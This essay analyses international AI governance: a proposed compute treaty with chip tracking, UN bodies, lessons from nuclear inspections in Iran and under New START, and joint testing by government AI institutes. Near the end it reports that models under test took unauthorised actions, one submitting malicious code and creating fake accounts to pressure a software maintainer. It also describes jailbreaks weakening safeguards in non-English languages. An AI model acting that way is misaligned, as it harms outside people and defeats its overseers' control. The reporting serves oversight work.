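States would have 120 days to declare their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, since either would make the limits easier to evade. Inspectors would enforce this restriction by interviewing researchers and checking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor.

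Their own figures show why the treaty cannot rely on finding chips alone. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. If larger clusters worked just as efficiently, the time would shrink in proportion:

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard Scher and colleagues expect it to be to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
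| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

A state could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks with a cluster that foreign intelligence services might miss. One such run would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, because the limit includes a safety margin. But the treaty would depend heavily on sales records and informants, so it offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

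An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that manages inspections. The draft lets states request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but the Council must approve each one by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Adopting that rule would require a larger Council, because a vote of two members can only be unanimous or tied.

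The main reasons for states to join would be that only members could own large clusters or make AI chips, and that members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. Taiwan, which China would not accept as a member state, could follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections.

A state that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could carry out what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These could also target states that had never joined. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Such enforcement could work against a small country with one illegal data centre, but it is hard to believe that China would bomb a data centre in Virginia, or that the United States would accept it as a lawful inspection measure if China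 did.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was concerned enough in 2025 to sign, so they describe a gradual route in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. Their governments set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs.
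3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the pause to work on AI safety and the social effects of superintelligence.
6. They develop superintelligence once they have solved these problems.

The treaty depends on great powers accepting inspection, on the chip supply chain staying concentrated enough to monitor, and on Washington and Beijing being able to bring their partners along. Most importantly, American and Chinese leaders must both believe that superintelligence could kill their own people, whoever builds it. That shared belief would make cheating much less attractive, so the treaty could survive a good deal of mutual distrust. But if only one government believes it, the other has a strong bargaining position and a reason to run a secret project.

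### Why chips may outlast a thaw

Barnett, who also helped to write the treaty, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He lists 15 ways and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The ratings are his own judgement, but they separate political obstacles from physical ones:

| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| States refuse international verification | Reversible |
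| Governments are unwilling to enforce limits | Reversible |
| Geopolitical changes | Difficult to reverse |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Governments lose track of new chip production | Difficult to reverse |
| Training methods keep improving | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |

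Barnett worries about three geopolitical changes: AI development spreading to more countries, fewer states following either Washington or Beijing, and a war between the United States and China. The first two would leave more governments to persuade. A war would end even basic talks and give both sides a reason to build more powerful AI quickly. In his scheme, geopolitical change also makes chips harder to track and states less willing to accept inspectors or punish violations.

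If a government refuses to admit inspectors, a new leader can reverse that with one decision. Finding chips that have passed through several resellers takes much longer, and Barnett writes that the widespread distribution of chips might be effectively irreversible. He is more hopeful about chips that a government has hidden in a few facilities, because that government could reveal them if it changed its mind.

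The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the world's stock. Suppose a thaw lets a million H100s go to thousands of small buyers, and inspectors later find 99% of them. Anyone who gathered the missing 10,000 in one place could carry out a banned training run in 28 hours.

Old chips soon become largely irrelevant to export controls, whose purpose is to keep a rival behind. They matter for much longer under a treaty that bans everyone from exceeding a fixed limit, because better training methods let the same chip do more each year. A missing H100 could therefore remain a problem until it breaks.

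All the geopolitical changes on Barnett's list are for the worse, but his argument implies that a friendlier relationship could also weaken future control if governments responded by selling chips freely. If relations then soured and later improved again, the governments might be ready to sign a treaty they could no longer verify. They would do better to agree on chip records before expanding the trade.

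Barnett recommends that governments discourage direct chip sales to small buyers and offer them remote access to large data centres instead. This would keep the chips where inspectors could find them later. He would also allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspection, since a factory can keep producing untracked chips for many years.

### The United Nations route

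Both designs give a few powerful states control over who gets chips. Working through the United Nations would include more states, although its current bodies have little power.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The dialogue is a regular meeting of governments and other interested groups, with the first two scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The founding resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. Neither can inspect data centres or give orders to governments.

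At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

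Guterres will not be in office to see it through, because his term ends with the year, as The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* notes. The American position is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

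China speaks more warmly of the UN but has also proposed its own body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the proposal as a Chinese contribution to global governance and recommends a system centred on the UN. The conference is based in Beijing, and most of the report's writers came from Chinese institutions, though a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the report. The report criticises export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate.

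A Chinese-led organisation could support the UN's work by training officials and sharing technology with poorer countries. It could also become a rival bloc. If it offered members Chinese chips and models without demanding inspections, a country shut out by Belfield's agreement could join the organisation instead.

### Does universal membership last longer?

A universal body that studies accidents or sets testing standards does not need an enemy, unlike CoCom, which lost its main purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. It can also survive an alliance shift, because a country that changes camps remains a member. Membership in such a body can be broad. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA.

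Universal membership also makes the rules look fairer. A country is more likely to accept limits on its data centres if it had a vote in setting them. The World Internet Conference adds that AI risks cross borders, so a group that leaves out much of the world cannot contain them.

Critics reply that governments achieve this broad membership by agreeing to weak obligations. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI diplomacy involves many companies and civil society groups, but that states still make the decisions and mostly produce soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. He also finds that although there are many international AI initiatives, only a few states take an active part in the most important ones. A long membership list may therefore be poor evidence of active participation.

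A treaty that nearly every country joins can still be strong. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and requires most of them to accept binding inspections. But it lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons and choose whether to open their civilian sites to inspectors. A similar bargain over AI would exempt the United States and China, which would defeat its purpose, because they have most of the computing power and develop most of the leading models.

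The critics are right about inspections and limits on training, at least for now. But supporters have the better case on scientific assessment and incident reporting, where even a non-binding commitment can produce useful information. A body open to all countries could do that work while a smaller group of countries agreed to stricter duties. The two should share technical standards, so a country could move from reporting to inspection without starting again.

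### Membership of the great powers

The case for the treaty would be strongest if both the United States and China joined, because each could slow down without letting the other get ahead. Other states would find it hard to stay out, since no major chip producer would sell to them. Belfield's agreement would also benefit, because a compute haven would have no large alternative supplier with China inside. Enforcement would be strong against small states but weak between the two powers, which would rely on watching each other and on the threat of resuming the race. This would also be the time to prepare for a breakdown, since copies of chip records in both capitals and a trained international staff would make it much easier to restart inspections later.

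Smaller countries could still resent a Council with two members. A UN forum would give them a place to object and to ask for computing power in return for accepting limits. It would not give them a veto over inspections, which would probably cause too much delay under a treaty that requires action within days.

If one great power left, the treaty would be more necessary and much less workable. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. No great power would do this willingly. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so a year's notice offers little protection if the chips keep running. The remaining power would probably leave too, because staying would mean accepting limits that its rival had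 rejected. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including kill switches in each other's clusters and chips that need approval from several countries to keep working. They left these out of the draft, and governments would find them even harder to accept than inspectors.

How well Belfield's agency would work depends on which power left. If China left, the agency would return to the allied membership he originally expected. If the United States left, the agency would lose the main chip designers and Washington's legal power over foreign factories. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory still withhold chips and equipment, but South Korea and Taiwan would hesitate to do this to the United States, which helps defend them. The agency could still set standards for its remaining members and keep its records up to date. If the United States returned after two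 years, the agency would still be working, though with a large gap in its American data.

If neither joined, the treaty would have no Council and no realistic means of enforcement. A smaller agency could still help middle powers test models and learn from accidents. Its inspectors would miss most of the world's AI computing power, which belongs to a few American companies. Host governments could admit inspectors to some of those companies' foreign data centres, but the companies might respond by building elsewhere.

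Such an agency would be most useful for practising inspections. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. These pools would make good test sites, since their users want the chips and would probably have fewer military secrets to protect than the great powers. The pools would also keep chips together in known places, as Barnett recommends. Inspectors could learn how to count the chips and check how they are used without exposing the users' data. If Washington and Beijing later decided they needed inspections, they could start with methods that had already worked in a real data centre.

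## Nuclear inspection after political reversals

The nuclear record is the best evidence on the fifth premise, that great powers accept inspection, because international inspectors have visited nuclear sites since 1962. That record includes an agency that survived the Cold War and two agreements that broke down after 2018.

### A strong plan that failed and a weak agency that lasted

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a new UN commission with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

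Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would destroy their bombs first and work out controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto, its main protection in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

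Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and Stalin had strong reasons to keep foreigners out of his laboratories. Still, the plan gave Moscow grounds to object, because it asked the Soviets to reveal their uranium mines while the Americans kept their weapons. An AI treaty that made the weaker power open its data centres first would meet the same objection.

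President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in December 1953, under which countries would share nuclear technology for peaceful uses and an agency would check that the recipients did not use it for weapons. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957 on this basis, with no authority over American or Soviet bombs. Its first inspectors visited a small Norwegian research reactor in 1962. Soviet diplomats opposed its inspections until about 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) greatly expanded its work from 1970.

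The IAEA kept working through the Cold War because Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries, such as West Germany, from getting the bomb. The United States walked out in 1982 in a dispute over Israel's credentials but returned the following year. Inspectors saw only a few civilian plants in either superpower and none of their weapons sites. The agency's survival is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to inspect third countries, but not that they will accept inspection themselves.

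Its record in those third countries is mixed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, took plutonium from some 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 but lost access again in 2009. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled six bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and opened its old plant records, so inspectors could work out how much weapons material it had made.

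### Two layers of access in Iran

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share in a process called enrichment. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%.

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in May 1974 and lasts as long as Iran stays in the NPT. It obliges Iran to report all its nuclear material and let inspectors check the reports. In July 2015 Iran took on further obligations in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stockpile and give inspectors much more access, in exchange for sanctions relief.

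| What inspectors could check | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Declared nuclear material and the plants that handle it | 1974 safeguards agreement | Regular visits until June 2025, very few since |
| Early designs for new nuclear plants | A rule attached to the safeguards agreement | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
| Undeclared sites | Additional Protocol, which Iran applied under the 2015 deal but never ratified | Iran stopped applying it in February 2021 |
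| Centrifuge workshops and uranium ore processing | 2015 deal | Iran ended access in February 2021 and removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022 |

President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept its commitments for another year. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began dropping them step by step on 8 May 2019 and abandoned the last of them on 23 February 2021. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60%.

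Inspections under the 1974 agreement continued after the United States left the deal. Inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025, more than seven years after the US withdrawal, and a pilot plant at Natanz the next day. The 1974 agreement sets no limit on enrichment but requires Iran to account for the product, so inspectors went on measuring uranium that the deal would have banned.

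Inspectors lost track of Iran's nuclear equipment much earlier than its enriched uranium. The IAEA relies on what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken series of observations and records. When Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in 2022, the agency lost that continuity for centrifuges and their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and it does not expect to restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges running at Natanz, but they could not tell how many others Iran had built.

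The safeguards agreement did not ensure that Iran followed every rule attached to it. Since 2021, Iran has ignored the design rule in the table, which requires a government to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA says the rule still binds Iran.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

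The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates what Iran had on the day the attacks began:

| Enrichment | Uranium in gas form (uranium hexafluoride) |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Another 834.4 kg was in other forms. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% material contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer say how much of the stockpile remains or where it is.

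Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by mid-November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, as the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in an IAEA statement (2025). Britain, France and Germany had restored UN sanctions from 28 September, using a clause in the 2015 arrangements that prevented Russia or China from vetoing the move. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution calling for more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

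The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. It resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited on 1–3 June. A US-Iran memorandum later that month was meant to halt the war and start 60 days of talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran still refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again, and Iran said inspections were impossible in wartime (Associated Press, 2026).

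The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, almost 15 months after it had found the breach. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The IAEA's rules require such a report, but the Board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a UK government statement (2026).

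In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran is thought to store its most enriched uranium. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A new agreement was not close either. Trump posted on 12 November that the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

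Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown, as its ambassador argued to the Board in Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*. This is partly right, because inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants in the week the bombing began. But the June 2025 strikes left 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities undamaged, and a year later inspectors could enter only the three at Bushehr. Damage cannot explain why the other ten undamaged facilities were closed to inspectors, though the renewed war may be part of the reason.

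Other governments may conclude that inspection helps attackers, because the plants that inspectors knew best were among the main targets. The choice of targets does not show that the attackers used the agency's information, and they had plenty of their own. Still, a government deciding whether to open its data centres to inspectors would have reason to ask for a promise that nobody will attack them.

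### New START and inspection between equals

The New START treaty, which took effect on 5 February 2011, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. According to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads.

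The two governments also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. They shared flight data from up to five missile launches a year. Each watched the other by satellite, and the treaty banned interference with that monitoring.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years without restarting inspections. Russia formally barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors could not get equal access to American sites, and in November it called off a meeting that might have resolved the dispute. The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department then found it could not certify Russian compliance. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and by March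 Russia had stopped sending the required notifications. The United States withheld its own data in response.

The data exchanges continued for almost three years after the inspections stopped. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* lists 1,474 warheads, 526 deployed missiles and bombers, and 761 launchers for Russia on 1 March 2022, all within the treaty's three limits. A pandemic could not interrupt the exchanges because sending data needs no travel, but Moscow was easily able to end them.

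After the suspension, Russia promised to keep to the limits. The United States could still use satellites to count Russia's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. By January 2025, American officials said they could no longer determine whether Russia was within the warhead limit.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep its limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

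### Why some inspections lasted longer

| | Iran's safeguards agreement | 2015 Iran deal | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding, with no fixed end date | Political commitments that the Security Council endorsed | Binding, with an end date |
| Parties | Iran and the IAEA | Iran and six powers | United States and Russia |
| What the inspected side received | Its standing in the NPT and access to nuclear trade | Sanctions relief | Equal inspections of its rival |
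| First shock | Strikes of June 2025 | US withdrawal in 2018 | Pandemic in 2020 |
| Inspections afterwards | Partial return, then Bushehr only | Continued for almost three years, until February 2021 | Never resumed |

The legal basis mattered in Iran, where inspections under the safeguards agreement continued for more than four years after the government had abandoned the nuclear deal. But a binding agreement cannot force a government to admit inspectors. Iran's is still in force, and inspectors have no access to most of its plants. New START was also binding, yet it failed sooner after its first shock than the Iran deal, which was only a political commitment. The law was most useful when a government was willing to let inspectors back in. The IAEA could return to Bushehr in June 2026 without negotiating a new agreement.

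The fact that New START had only two parties explains more of its failure. Each side allowed inspections in exchange for its own, so once Russia felt that it was not getting its share, it had a reason to stop the American ones. In Iran, the inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own staff, budget and Board, and they continued to work there after the United States left the nuclear deal.

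Iran accepted the extra access in 2015 partly in return for sanctions relief, and losing that relief gave it a reason to withdraw the access. The deal was probably still worthwhile, because the safeguards agreement alone would never have let inspectors track centrifuges from the workshop onward. The mistake was to make all of the extra access depend on sanctions relief. Negotiators could have asked Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol at the start, in return for the first sanctions relief, so that the protocol would have remained legally binding after the United States left. The deal instead scheduled ratification for 2023, five years after the American withdrawal.

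Countries' own monitoring methods, such as satellites, lasted longest because they needed no one's permission. Satellites showed missile silos in Russia and traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, but not the warheads inside the missiles or the contents of the trucks. For AI, satellites could probably find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they could not show what its chips were computing.

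These explanations are hard to separate with only three cases. Iran may have kept admitting safeguards inspectors mainly to avoid an attack or to keep Russian and Chinese support, in which case the law mattered less.

### Is uranium easier to count than computation?

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that even these modest results are too optimistic for AI. Uranium does not disappear or copy itself, so inspectors can check a plant much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

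missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 88 kg, its operator has to explain the 2 kg difference, some of which may be measurement error or material stuck in pipes. Enrichment also leaves physical traces. In early 2023, inspectors at Fordow found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% Iran had declared.

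Computation leaves no such residue. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has recommended films. Gaps in inspection are also more damaging for chips than for uranium. If nobody has processed the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had in June 2025, inspectors could weigh it tomorrow and find the same amount. At the speeds assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours, or about 470 runs of that size in 18 months. An inspector who then returned could find every chip in place and learn nothing about those runs.

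This objection is right, and it suggests that the agency's work on centrifuges is a better guide to AI than its work on uranium. Centrifuges, like chips, are manufactured goods that people can move and hide, and the IAEA permanently lost track of them when workshop monitoring stopped. An AI inspectorate would have an advantage because far fewer factories can make advanced chips than can make centrifuges. It would still need to record production continuously and have evidence of what the chips had done as well as where they were.

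### What a broken inspection system keeps

Inspection becomes more necessary when relations break down. Iran's missing stockpile and Russia's uncounted warheads worry governments because relations are bad. Inspection can still be useful when relations improve. The first regular on-site inspections of American and Soviet missiles began in 1988, when relations were improving quickly.

Participation is harder to judge because a country can remain a member and admit almost no inspectors. Iran, for example, is still in the NPT and still has a safeguards agreement. A membership list would not show this kind of withdrawal, so an AI agency should publish how many of its planned inspections took place.

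Enforcement was weak in every case. The IAEA's Board could only report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. The clause that restored UN sanctions avoided those vetoes, as Baruch had wanted, but Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. Restoring them also didn't bring the inspectors back. New START had no independent body to which either party could appeal. Military strikes destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but they also ended most of the inspections that could have shown what was left.

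Resuming inspections depends on staff and records, and the IAEA has kept its staff. In September 2025 it still had 122 inspectors designated for Iran, and donors had pledged enough to pay for work under the 2015 deal until January 2026. All of that work, including the Additional Protocol, would cost about €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of 400 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. An AI agency could therefore afford to keep a trained team on standby through a long dispute.

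Records are harder to preserve. When Iran ended access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, it let the agency's cameras keep running but kept the recordings. Under a later agreement, the agency could have received them and filled much of the gap in its knowledge. Iran removed the cameras 16 months later without having handed over the recordings. Data centres could keep similar sealed logs of how they used their chips and store copies in a neutral country, where neither side could open them alone. A government that stopped cooperating could still switch off the logging, but it could not destroy the earlier records.

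## The network of government AI safety institutes

Most AI safety institutes, several of which have dropped "safety" from their names, have no legal right to see a model before its release. They depend on AI companies for access, much as nuclear inspectors depend on governments. Ten of the institutes form an international network, which Belfield hoped would grow into an AI agency. The network has already been through a change of government in Washington and an American request that companies keep new models from British testers, so its dependence on the United States is easier to judge than that of proposals that haven't been tried.

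### What joint testing requires

An institute tries to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Testers may ask the model to break into a practice computer network or try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

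Such early tests need the developer's help. Once a model is on the market, anyone can test the public version. Some developers also publish a model's weights, so an institute can download them and run the model on its own computers without asking the developer.

Institutes need common methods to compare results, because a small change in the wording of a prompt or the number of attempts can change a score considerably. They also have to agree on what to keep secret. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Published questions could help an attacker, or could end up in a model's training data and no longer be a fair test.

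Finally, an institute needs skilled staff and secure computers. In July 2026, models that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, but a developer or a foreign government could reasonably want better security before sharing its next model.

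### From Bletchley to Seoul

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce the first two institutes around the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agree to cooperate on the science of AI safety |
| November 2024 | The network launches in San Francisco, with the United States as chair |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its body the AI Security Institute |
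| June 2025 | The American body becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | The network takes a new name and Britain becomes its coordinator |
| July 2026 | Members meet in Seoul and complete their first guidance document |

The renamed institutes also got new priorities. The British government told its institute to concentrate on security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The US Commerce Secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, adds in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that US work in the network is meant to "counter authoritarian influence."

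The network has become more technical too. It was renamed from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirms the change and lists the members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. Measurement is less contentious than safety, which probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay.

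The United States gave up the leading role but kept much of its influence over methods. CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and NIST notes that the resulting list of agreed practices reflects many of CAISI's efforts. The July 2026 guidance, which no member has to follow, builds on existing publications, mainly an American one. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and record what happened.

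### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Subject | American role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages | Joint leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis |
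| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Open and closed models, mostly unnamed | Fraud, leaks of private data, and cybersecurity | None |

The roles come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the published records of all three exercises. The first exercise was a pilot in which the American institute found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

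*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests in the second exercise. Members translated about 700 English prompts, some harmless and some designed to get a harmful answer, into nine languages. Singapore put them to both models. Another AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its judgements.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's rules. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers, according to Adan and colleagues. These findings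 are early, since each language had a single run and most had few reviewers.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. The safe response is to leave that tweet out or ask the user. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. Even on the most favourable combinations of model and risk, agents passed 60 to 70% of tasks, whereas the best score in the earlier chat tests was about 99%.

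The gap overstates how unsafe the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use its tools. The more useful result is that two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. A government relying on automated scoring would therefore have missed a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same hacking tests on two open models and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate the agents' ability. An institute testing alone could easily mistake such a fault for a weakness in the model.

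The network's members shared the work unevenly. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise and ran the models themselves. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the exercises. They caution that the documents are not enough to determine whether this was a choice.

The network published three exercises in eight months but had published no more as of October 2026. Some members have continued in smaller groups. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a test with South Korea that followed up the third exercise with more realistic office and customer service tasks.

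### How much depends on Washington?

The joint tests depended little on the US government. Nine members carried out the third and largest without American participation. The tests also required little cooperation from companies, since Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are open-weight models. Two of the three were made by American companies, which could stop publishing the weights of new models but cannot recall copies that institutes have already downloaded.

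Early access is another matter. The British institute has no power to compel a company to share a model, and the leading developers are mostly American. Several events in 2026 showed how quickly Washington could interrupt their cooperation:

- In June the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, though similar American organisations did get access (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).
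- On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.
- On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

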